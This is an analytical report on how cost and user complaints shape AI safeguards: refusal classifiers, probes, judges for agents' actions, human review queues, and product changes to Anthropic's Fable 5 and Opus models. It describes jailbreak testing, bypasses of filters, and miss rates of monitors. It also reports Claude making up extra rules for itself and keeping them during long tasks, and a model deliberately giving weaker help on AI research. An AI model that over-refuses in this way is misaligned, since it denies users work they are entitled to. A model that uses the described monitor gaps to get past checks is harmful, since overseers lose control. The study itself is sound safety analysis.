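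A repeat of the experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model of the same size that refuses far more readily. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of tasks, and the correlations between repeated runs varied too widely, from 0.17 to 0.50, to serve as a comparison. All seven safeguards together stopped all 300 attacks, but they also refused every harmless prompt. The model had already refused half of the matched harmless prompts without any safeguard. Without the separate classifier, the stack let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

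Both models are small and old by the standards of commercial systems in 2026, and developers such as Anthropic train their classifiers for the subjects that worry them most. The harmless prompts are also unusual. The benchmark's own prompts are counterparts to harmful tasks, and a further 400 came from OR-Bench, which was designed to collect prompts that models would refuse. The assembled stack refused 398 of those 400 on Vicuna, but it would not necessarily refuse nearly all ordinary requests.

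An automated grader decided whether each attack had succeeded, which adds some uncertainty. One of the researchers relabelled 618 answers, most of them difficult for the grader, and counted more successes than the grader had. With those labels, the correlation between runs with no safeguard fell slightly, to 0.594. No pair of safeguards exceeded that figure, and pairs involving the separate classifier stayed below it. The conclusion about correlation therefore did not depend on the grader. Grading errors matter more for the smaller differences between safeguards.

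### Rules and model judges for agents' actions

An AI agent can run commands and change files, so some developers check each action before the agent carries it out. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether different kinds of check fail on the same actions. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of a proposed action. The other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one that the records identify as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They examined 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked and 379 allowed. The error rates exclude the remaining 180, which called for a warning.

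The rules missed 13.4% of the actions that should have been blocked, and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% of these actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. If two judges that each missed 10.5% made independent errors, 1.1% would get past both, but 5.2% did.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

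where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. Two layers with independent errors give n = 2. The two judges come out at 1.3, so adding the second gave about a third of the benefit that independence would have provided, on this logarithmic scale. Buying judges from different companies did not solve the problem. On a smaller set of actions, GPT-5.5 and a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek together were worth 1.26 layers.

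Judges could also send an action to a person for review, and Yang calculated every result twice, counting these referrals first as caught and then as missed. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if somebody dealt with its referrals and 9.8% if nobody did. The number of dangerous actions missed by both GPT-5.5 and the smallest Anthropic judge rose from 6 to 31 when referrals counted as missed.

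The study had no human reviewers, so it does not measure how well they work. The calculation still shows how cutting one layer of safeguards could weaken another whose settings stay the same. If a developer reduces its review staff and referred actions go ahead unread, the judge's miss rate rises about sevenfold. If the system instead holds referred actions until someone reads them, the protection remains but customers wait longer, which could lead to new complaints.

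A package of additional rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's own misses by 20%. When Yang added it to stacks that combined the rules with three judges, it stopped no further dangerous actions, because at least one judge in each stack had already caught everything new that the package caught. The rule layer's miss rate alone would have suggested a useful gain, so a developer would have had to test the whole stack to know how far the improved rules allowed it to loosen another layer.

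A judge's threshold can also shift with how the researcher presents the actions. In one collection, a judge recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 6 harmless ones. In a later collection with the same recorded version but different instructions and batches, it missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. An outsider who saw only the fall in misses might credit the developer with a better safeguard, while one who compared the collections in the opposite order might suspect the developer of loosening the safeguard because of complaints.

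The apparent independence of rules and judges is the less secure of the two main findings. The data did not meet the statistical criteria Yang had set for establishing it. The rules and most of the test actions came from the same software project, whose team had added rules when earlier tests exposed gaps. On 189 actions in areas the rules did not target, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous ones. On risky commands assembled by another team, the rules and each of the judges missed most cases, and the overlap in their errors was about midway between independence and complete overlap. No adversary adapted to the checks in any of these tests, so the results give little evidence of how well the checks would stop someone who designs an action to get past both.

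### Training for safe partial answers

The strongest experimental challenge to the idea that fewer refusals mean less protection comes from OpenAI. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training forces a model into a poor choice between answering a doubtful request in full and refusing it completely, and that small changes in wording can determine which it does. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for igniting fireworks but refused a slightly reworded request for the same information.

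Their method, safe completions, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intention. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. During the next stage of training, it receives a reward

r = h × s,

where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, both from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it does not help. A partial answer can earn a high reward if it gives the user something useful and leaves out the dangerous detail. For the nurse asking about an overdose, this could mean advice on the danger and on urgent treatment without a precise lethal quantity.

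Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, then compared them on about 9,000 prompts about sensitive subjects from ChatGPT traffic. The version trained on safe completions was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe as the other on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. On malicious prompts, they scored more than one point higher on a four-point scale, mostly because this version offered warnings and alternatives where the other only refused.

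Released models differed in the same direction. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 points when it was malicious. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method.

Mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, an automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A miss rate that counts every unsafe answer equally would not show this improvement. A looser safeguard could let through more unsafe answers and still reduce total harm if each answer contained less usable detail.

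The one exception in the controlled comparison was malicious requests about illegal activity, where the new method produced slightly more unsafe answers than refusal training did. Yuan and colleagues say these additional failures are probably less severe. Still, for a developer concerned about the worst requests, the large gain in helpfulness came with a small loss of safety.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity as part of the work. Under the old policy, the model refused prompts that sought advice on wrongdoing or too closely resembled such requests. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model may now describe in general terms how car thieves operate. Refusal therefore applied to fewer requests, while the new training restricted what the answers contained. Because the automated safety grader applied OpenAI's content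 policies, an answer that counted as unsafe under the old policy could count as safe under a more permissive one.

Three to five human reviewers judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's rules. They rated 90% of answers from the safe-completion version as safe, compared with 87% from the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. The improvement in helpfulness is therefore unlikely to have come only from a looser definition of safety.

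OpenAI ran these tests itself, on prompts from its own product. Unlike Alotaibi and Ahmed, it did not use a search that adapted to each safeguard, so the tests do not establish how well the new training holds up against determined attackers.

A developer can also make refusals less frustrating without answering more requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping the model's existing boundary between answering and refusing, but steering its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This might reduce complaints without increasing misses, although users who need the withheld information would still not get it.

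With safe completions, an output classifier that used to receive a short refusal has to assess a longer, partly helpful answer on a dangerous subject. If its threshold stays the same, it may block some of the answers that the new training was meant to allow, which would give the developer a reason to loosen the classifier too.

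## What classifiers cost in computing and delay, and how developers cut it

An output classifier also needs more computing power to check a longer, partly helpful answer. Developers have measured in detail how much computing power classifiers use and published what they did to reduce it. Because they recorded misses and false positives too, their results give some indication of whether pressure to cut costs weakens safeguards or improves them.

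### Where the cost and delay come from

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token it processes, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters adds about 8 billion operations, or 15%, when it reads the same token. A classifier as large as the main model would add 100%. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, likewise warn that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost.

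Classifiers can also make users wait. If an input classifier has to check a question before the main model starts, the time it takes adds to the wait for the first word. If an output classifier needed the complete answer, the user would see nothing until the model had finished. The token-by-token output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built avoids this wait by predicting, from the words so far, whether the whole answer will be harmful. It stores its earlier calculations and processes only the newest token each time, so it can keep pace with the main model.

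Checking an answer as it appears has drawbacks. The system cannot take back words the user has already read. One high score is enough to stop an answer, so a long answer gives the classifier hundreds of chances to stop it wrongly. The stop can also fail, as it did during Anthropic's tests, when a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

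An activation probe avoids most of the computing by reusing the main model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model answers, without processing the text separately. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results into a single score. For a 27-billion-parameter model with 46 layers, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, roughly one twenty-thousandth of what the small classifier needs.

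### Anthropic's first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype that put protection first. They made both of its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model the classifiers were protecting. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a dangerous subject, and offered up to $15,000 for one. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate the researchers called impractical.

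To make a version that a company could deploy, the researchers built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the list of permitted subjects and reset the thresholds. They tested it on attempts to get information about chemical weapons, using types of attack that were not in the training data. The system refused over 95% of these attacks with the classifiers, compared with 14% for the main model alone. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

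As the bell-curve model assumes, the researchers first set limits on false positives, then chose the thresholds that stopped the most attacks within those limits. One limit allowed no more than half a percentage point of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Better training still allowed them to reduce both kinds of error. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's subjects, the system refused about 1.74% of real traffic instead of 44%. It also stopped more of the attacks that testers had tried on the prototype. The testers had no chance to adapt to the new system, so the comparison favors it, but moving the thresholds alone to cut refusals this much would have let far more attacks through.

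Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones caught more attacks at the same false-positive limit. A developer who shrinks a classifier to save money therefore loses protection unless something else improves.

### A cheaper successor

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei as lead authors. They wrote that the earlier system's computing demands and refusals had limited its use. Testers had also found weaknesses that arose because one classifier read only the question and the other only the answer. The researchers made three changes, one at a time, and had people try to break the system after each.

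The first change replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question that prompted it. This increased computing by 50%, because a model the size of Claude Haiku now had to read the answers as well as the questions. But testers found serious vulnerabilities at about half the previous rate.

The researchers next built a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a classifier three times its size. The small classifier cannot refuse anything by itself, so it can flag exchanges freely without annoying users. The new system used less than a fifth as much computing as the exchange classifier. Newer models and a faster pipeline alone cut computing to a third, so better engineering saved more than sending less traffic to the large classifier.

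The last change replaced the small classifier with a probe. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

| System | Computing (earlier system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
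| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The computing column compares the classifier systems with each other, so the final system's 3.5% is not the computing it adds to the main model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts that addition at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, which is fairly close to the 0.8% you get by taking 3.5% of the original system's 23.7% overhead.

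These results are the best evidence that pressure on costs can improve a safeguard. The final system uses about one-thirtieth of the computing of the one it replaced, refuses less and has a lower measured vulnerability rate. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier therefore stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less computing.

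#### How firm the improvement is

The vulnerability rates are based on few discoveries. The first and last systems had 14 between them. If the two were equally easy to break, and chance divided those discoveries in proportion to attempts, the last system would have one or none about 15% of the time. The evidence that newer systems are harder to break is stronger when the three newer ones are combined. They had 8 discoveries in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, a difference that chance would produce roughly one time in twenty.

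The tests differed in other ways besides the number of attempts. The systems protected three different Claude models. From the cascade onwards, the researchers raised the top reward to $35,000, gave testers sample questions with marking schemes, and replaced four of the eight target questions. The extra money and help should have made the later systems easier to break, which counts in their favour. But the table leaves out universal jailbreaks that skilled testers outside the reward programme found for the two-classifier cascade, with much effort and automated tools.

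Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's publicity suggests. The company reports an 87% drop, comparing the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points measured in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when the final system is compared with the researchers' own version of the earlier system, which refused 0.073%. The final system refuses more than either of the two systems immediately before it, although the figures come from different periods and models.

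All of this evidence comes from the developer and covers one group of dangerous subjects. It also measures only methods that work on most of the questions, so the vulnerability rate would not show a change that let users get many more single harmful answers without a reliable way to get them.

#### Misses in a cascade

Unlike an extra layer in the stacks discussed so far, an extra stage in a cascade can let more attacks through, because a harmful request succeeds if either stage clears it. Suppose the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 10% of those it receives. The cascade then misses 11.8%, compared with 10% if the second stage read everything. Sharma and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold in their two-classifier cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

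A developer could also save money by raising the threshold for passing traffic on to the larger classifier. The probe uses almost no computing, so the classifiers' total use depends mainly on how much traffic reaches the larger one. Halving that share would nearly halve the total, reduce refusals slightly, and let through any attacks in the traffic that the larger classifier no longer checks. But the saving would equal only about half of 1% of the main model's computing. A developer whose classifiers use this little computing has much less reason to weaken them than one whose classifiers use 23.7%.

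### Google DeepMind's weights for errors

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Instead of setting a false-positive limit, they chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates:

weighted error = Σ(weight × error rate) / Σ(weights).

The researchers gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The data for choosing the threshold contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so in practice it depended on the ratio of 50 to 5. The weight of 2 affected only how the researchers scored the finished classifiers. They had also tried fixed limits on false positives, but the results fluctuated confusingly.

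They explain that they chose the weights because attacks are rare. (They write "true negatives", apparently a slip for "true positives".) The false-alarm rate is a share of harmless requests, which far outnumber attacks, while the miss rate is a share of attacks. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, a billion requests contain 100,000 attacks. A false-alarm rate of 0.7% then produces about 7 million false alarms, while a miss rate of 8.6% lets through only 8,600 attacks. Giving both rates the same weight would mean accepting another 10 million false alarms to stop 1,000 more attacks.

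The researchers had first given missed attacks a weight of 1. This produced fewer false alarms but, in their words, "extremely high false negative rates", so they raised the weight to 5. They report results for both choices. For the probe they selected for most of their experiments, the rates were:

| Error | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
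| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Misses on short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Misses on very long prompts | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Misses on conversations of several turns | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Misses on attacks rewritten by another model | 69.6% | 42.5% |

With the rates for short ordinary prompts and short attacks, the earlier formula for d gives 3.8 in both columns. The probe therefore distinguished the two kinds of request equally well under either weighting, and only its threshold moved. The bell-curve model predicts this trade-off, and the probe is similar to a classifier in commercial use. Google DeepMind says the research informed the probes it deployed in Gemini, but the live system may not use the same weights.

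#### Commercial pressure or sound statistics

A weight of 50 for false alarms and 5 for misses looks like a company putting customers' convenience before safety. Whether it is depends on two quantities that the weights combine. Let π be the share of requests that are attacks, and suppose that one missed attack does as much harm as V false alarms. The harm per request is then

(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × V × miss rate.

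A ratio of 10 to 1 between the weights therefore implies that V = (1 − π) / 10π. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, V is about 1,000, meaning the rule treats one missed attack as equal to about 1,000 false alarms. If 1 in 100 is an attack, V is only about 10. Many people would accept interrupting a thousand programmers to stop one serious cyberattack, and would not let an attack through just to spare ten programmers an interruption.

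Kramár and colleagues explain their published weights by saying that attacks are rare and that they want almost never to block ordinary prompts. The rarity of attacks is a fact about traffic that any careful statistician would take into account, but the wish to avoid blocking ordinary prompts is a preference, and a commercial company has obvious reasons for it. They give no figure for either, so readers cannot tell how much each one influenced the weights.

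The one recorded change favoured catching more attacks, the opposite of what one would expect from commercial pressure, but it was made in research and not by a product team with a sales target. A dated history of the weights in the live system would be more informative, because weights based on statistics should change only when the developer learns more about how common or harmful attacks are.

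#### Cheap probes and long prompts

Cost also influenced how the researchers trained their probes. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and training a probe on prompts of that length cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. But of two standard designs trained only on short prompts, the simplest linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts and a more elaborate one missed 88%, failures that tests on short prompts alone would not have revealed.

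The researchers avoided most of the extra cost by designing probes that detect a strong signal in one part of a prompt instead of averaging over all of it. The probe they selected missed 3.0% of attacks in long prompts without having trained on long prompts, compared with 1.3% for a probe that had. As with Anthropic's successor system, pressure to save money led to a better design, though here the expensive method still missed fewer attacks.

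They also built a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version had a lower weighted error than sending everything to Flash, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more traffic to Flash made the results worse, so spending more on computing would not have improved protection. The margins of error were wide, and those of most versions overlapped.

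### Checking what agents do

Monitoring takes more computing when the model is an agent, because each action may need its own check. *The Agent Knew* (2026) compares two ways of predicting whether an agent is about to do something unauthorised. One uses a separate model that reasons in writing before giving its verdict. Even with favourable assumptions, this model used 4 to 8 times as much computing as the agent's own turn, and 41 to 64 times as much for agents that use only some of their parameters for each token. A monitor of this kind would therefore raise costs far beyond the doubling that Google DeepMind warned of.

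The monitor was also slow. One call took 33 seconds, while the three agents took between 6 and 30 seconds over their own turns. The alternative was a readout of the agent's internal signals. Obtaining the signals took up to a tenth of a second, and the readout then took under 20 microseconds. *MCAIR* (2026) reports that its own probe took under 0.2 milliseconds per call, excluding the time needed to move the signals to the processor that scores them. Developers may also want a separate probe for each kind of misbehaviour, so *GateWatch* (2026) tests 1,000 running at once.

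Anthropic uses a cascade to check actions in Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software. In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks each risky action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first stage that gives a yes or no, followed by a slower stage that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

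Here the additional computing reduced both interruptions and protection. Under the bell-curve model, d rises from 2.9 to 3.6, so the two stages together are the better detector. A detector of that quality could have kept misses at 6.6% and still reduced wrongful blocks to about 2%. Anthropic instead used the whole improvement to reduce wrongful blocks, and gave up some of the original protection to reduce them further. The miss rates come from only 52 real actions, so they differ by about five actions. In a test with 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, misses also rose, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

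Anthropic says auto mode, whose classifier misses 17%, is a large improvement for users who had switched off all permission prompts. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

To avoid delaying routine programming, Anthropic also lets edits to files inside the user's own project skip the classifier. It reasons that users can inspect and undo such edits later. This exemption is a sensible way to save time, but Anthropic could widen it whenever users complain of slowness.

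The classifier has since become stricter in at least one respect. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, ran artificial attacks against it, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the user's files and settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the share of these attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The company does not report how wrongful blocks changed.

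In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic told early users that the checks might slightly increase their costs and waiting times. In August 2026, the company stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier's computing. Those users no longer have a financial reason to turn it off, but each check now reduces Anthropic's margin.

### From flags to the review queue

A classifier's threshold also determines how much work human reviewers receive. For illustration, a flag rate of 0.05% would produce 500,000 flags from a billion requests. Developers do not send every flag to a person, but if they did, and each took five minutes, the work would occupy more than 20 full-time reviewers for a year. A threshold that halved the flag rate would halve that work, and a manager could then leave posts unfilled while the remaining reviewers kept up as well as before.

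When a classifier misses more harmful requests, protection can fall by more than the change in the miss rate suggests. Suppose reviewers examine an account once it has collected three flags, and a would-be poisoner sends ten harmful requests. If the classifier misses 43% of harmful requests, the account reaches the reviewers 98% of the time. If it misses 72%, as in the earlier example with a tenfold lower false-positive limit, the account reaches them only 56% of the time, even though the review rule and the number of reviewers are the same. The calculation assumes that each request is flagged or missed independently, but someone who has found wording that works would reuse it and attract even fewer flags.

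Flags on harmless activity also tend to cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe that flags about 5% of an agent's calls in tasks where the agent does nothing wrong. If the flags fell at random, 69% of those tasks would contain at least one, but only 59% did. A developer who reviews flagged calls one at a time would plan to review about 5% of calls, while one who stops the whole task at the first flag would interrupt more than half of harmless tasks. Even with the same classifier, the second developer has a much stronger reason to raise the threshold for flagging.

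Reviewers with too many flags may also miss the important ones, so a looser threshold could make review more effective. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of cases, then becomes steadily less reliable. With a capacity of 50 cases, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when every action went to the reviewer, but only 22% did when 72% of actions went to the reviewer. The result follows from the assumption about fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, and a developer could get the same benefit by hiring more reviewers.

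Anthropic has some evidence of reviewer fatigue. In its study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. The researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Testers rejected these commands only 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not trained reviewers and had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was promoting the classifier. Even so, the decline within sessions suggests that giving people more commands to review adds less protection than the number of extra reviews implies.

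OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's coding agents produces a much smaller review queue. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*, a model reads each conversation within 30 minutes after it ends, so nobody has to wait for the check, but it comes too late to block an action. Over the monitoring period, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts that people had to review. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor covers 99.9% of this traffic and that staff see only the conversations it flags as problematic. If a developer loosened such a monitor, reviewers would have no other routine way to see the conversations it stopped flagging.

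## What developers changed after users complained of over-refusal

Engineering papers show how far a developer can reduce false positives and how that affects misses, but we have to look at changes to products on sale to see what developers do when customers complain. For each change, we need to know what users objected to, which layer the developer tightened or loosened, what reason it gave, and whether it changed other layers at the same time. Users complain most just after a developer has tightened a safeguard, so a history built from complaints starts when products are near their strictest. Later changes will therefore tend to look like loosening, even if a product ends up stricter than it was a year earlier.

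In the earliest well-known cases, users complained in 2023 that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2 refused harmless requests, such as questions about how to "kill" a running computer process. Both companies then advertised lower refusal rates for the successors, Claude 3 and Llama 3, in the spring of 2024. The safeguard that changed was refusal training. Cui and colleagues tested successive Llama models and found that as refusals fell, safety declined. Meta released a separate filter, Llama Guard 2, alongside Llama 3, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it.

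### Opus 4.7's cyber filters

Anthropic's Opus 4.7 drew complaints in April 2026 because its filters blocked legitimate technical work. SC Media, a computer security trade publication, reported that users had seen the filters flag ordinary software development, research on protein structures and teaching material on security. Customers of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, had the same trouble, and one posted a complaint titled *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*. Someone who appeared to be on Cursor's staff replied that the filters were noticeably stricter than those on Opus 4.6 and suggested three other models, two of them from Anthropic's competitors. A false positive could therefore quickly cost Anthropic business.

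The complaints concerned safeguards that block cyber requests, which had barely existed before. In a note to a later test, Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 had none. Anthropic's next major release, two months later, had far stricter safeguards, which suggests that complaints of this kind do not reliably loosen them.

### Fable 5 and the cost of launching quickly

Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic offered only to selected security organisations. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about computer security, biology or chemistry, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the system tells the user. The same happens when the classifiers detect distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own model.

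Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests, partly to save time. The launch post says the company tuned them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) later explained that waiting for a more exact biology filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The launch mattered a good deal to the company, which had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before it, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). In this case, wanting to sell a product sooner led to a stricter filter, because a crude filter takes less time to build than a precise one.

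Haste might still have weakened the review before release. Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. It reports that outside testers found no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. The company also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for attacks spread over many requests. The classifiers and the later examination of accounts therefore became stricter on the same day.

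Biologists had the most to complain about. According to Silicon Canals, when asked what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease), the model handed the question to Opus 4.8. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds that independent testers could not fully evaluate the model. On one programming benchmark, Opus 4.8 took over every time. Some testers also withheld their own questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days, so both the filter and the retention rule were driving customers away.

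#### How often Fable 5 handed requests over

Some accounts of the launch say that 0.05% of queries went to Opus 4.8, and others say under 5% of sessions. Anthropic's launch post supports the second figure, which it gives as an average. The first may come from confusion with an earlier Anthropic system, a cascade with a probe, which refused 0.05% of production traffic in the January 2026 paper. That system protected a different model and covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

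Both numbers could be true, because a session contains many queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a handover, about 5% of sessions with 100 queries would include at least one. For Fable 5, though, Anthropic gave the session figure. That figure is an average over all users, and a biologist at launch would have seen far more handovers than a novelist.

### Hidden limits on AI research

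Fable 5 also had a restriction that users could not see. Its 319-page system card disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems companies use to train large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Unlike a biologist, who would see a notice, an AI researcher would get a worse answer and have no way of knowing why.

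Researchers objected within hours, many of them mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote of "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Anthropic apologised and withdrew the hidden limits within two days.

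Anthropic kept the restriction but changed how it worked. According to the system card's change log, the new version sends such requests to an Opus model, as the other filters do. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the visibility but thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category of refusals.

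Secrecy had also protected this safeguard from commercial pressure. Users don't complain about a slightly worse answer if they don't suspect anything is wrong, so the support desk never heard about hidden false positives. Now that users can see when the filter stops them, Anthropic will hear about its mistakes. This openness made the company more honest with its customers and the filter easier to correct, but the team that runs the filter will now face the same pressure to loosen its safeguard as every other team.

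The restriction also had a commercial purpose. According to Infobae, a Latin American news site citing the magazine *Wired*, Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from using Fable 5 to develop rival systems. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* interprets the policy the same way and specifically mentions Chinese competitors. A developer trying to meet a revenue target has no revenue-based reason to loosen a filter that protects its revenue, and may have reason to tighten it.

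#### The accusations return in November

In November 2026, users again accused Claude of sabotage, this time in long machine-learning projects. Infobae reports that Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained the model to obstruct work. He acknowledged the hidden limits of June and attributed part of the new problems to what Anthropic calls excessive caution, in which Claude makes up extra rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, in the newer Opus 5.5 and in its internal work.

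If Arbus is right, this over-refusal comes from the main model's behaviour rather than from a threshold someone chose. As a temporary remedy, he suggested that users ask Claude to review its rules and drop those it no longer needs, while Anthropic worked on a correction for later versions. He also asked users for their session identifiers so that the company could distinguish this problem from the withdrawn restrictions, which users had been unable to do themselves.

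Arbus added that Anthropic had trained a later model, Fable 5.2, to perform about as well as Opus 5.5 at research on language models. If Fable 5.2 is otherwise the stronger model, Anthropic would have moved a limit from a filter into training, where users would notice it less easily. Infobae's account is too brief to show whether Arbus meant this or was only assuring users that the model had kept its abilities.

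### A government order tightens the filter

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement that followed as a fragile truce.

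Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company changed to end the standoff. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and it acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to have a team watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. Filtering and review both became stricter, as they had at the launch. A ban that takes a company's best product off sale for more than two weeks can outweigh many complaints from programmers.

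The tightening may have added little safety. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack as Fable 5. It said the bypass had produced routine defensive work that the filter blocked only as a precaution. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, but if its tests are sound, it accepted more false positives mainly to satisfy the government.

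### What later models and updates changed

The loosening began in July with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* presents as close to Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected the new model's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Users may search source code for vulnerabilities, but the classifiers still block them from searching compiled programs, simulating break-ins and writing attack code. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reported that the classifiers' intervention rate on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. Thezvi saw little change in the measures of resistance to attack and called it a great trade.

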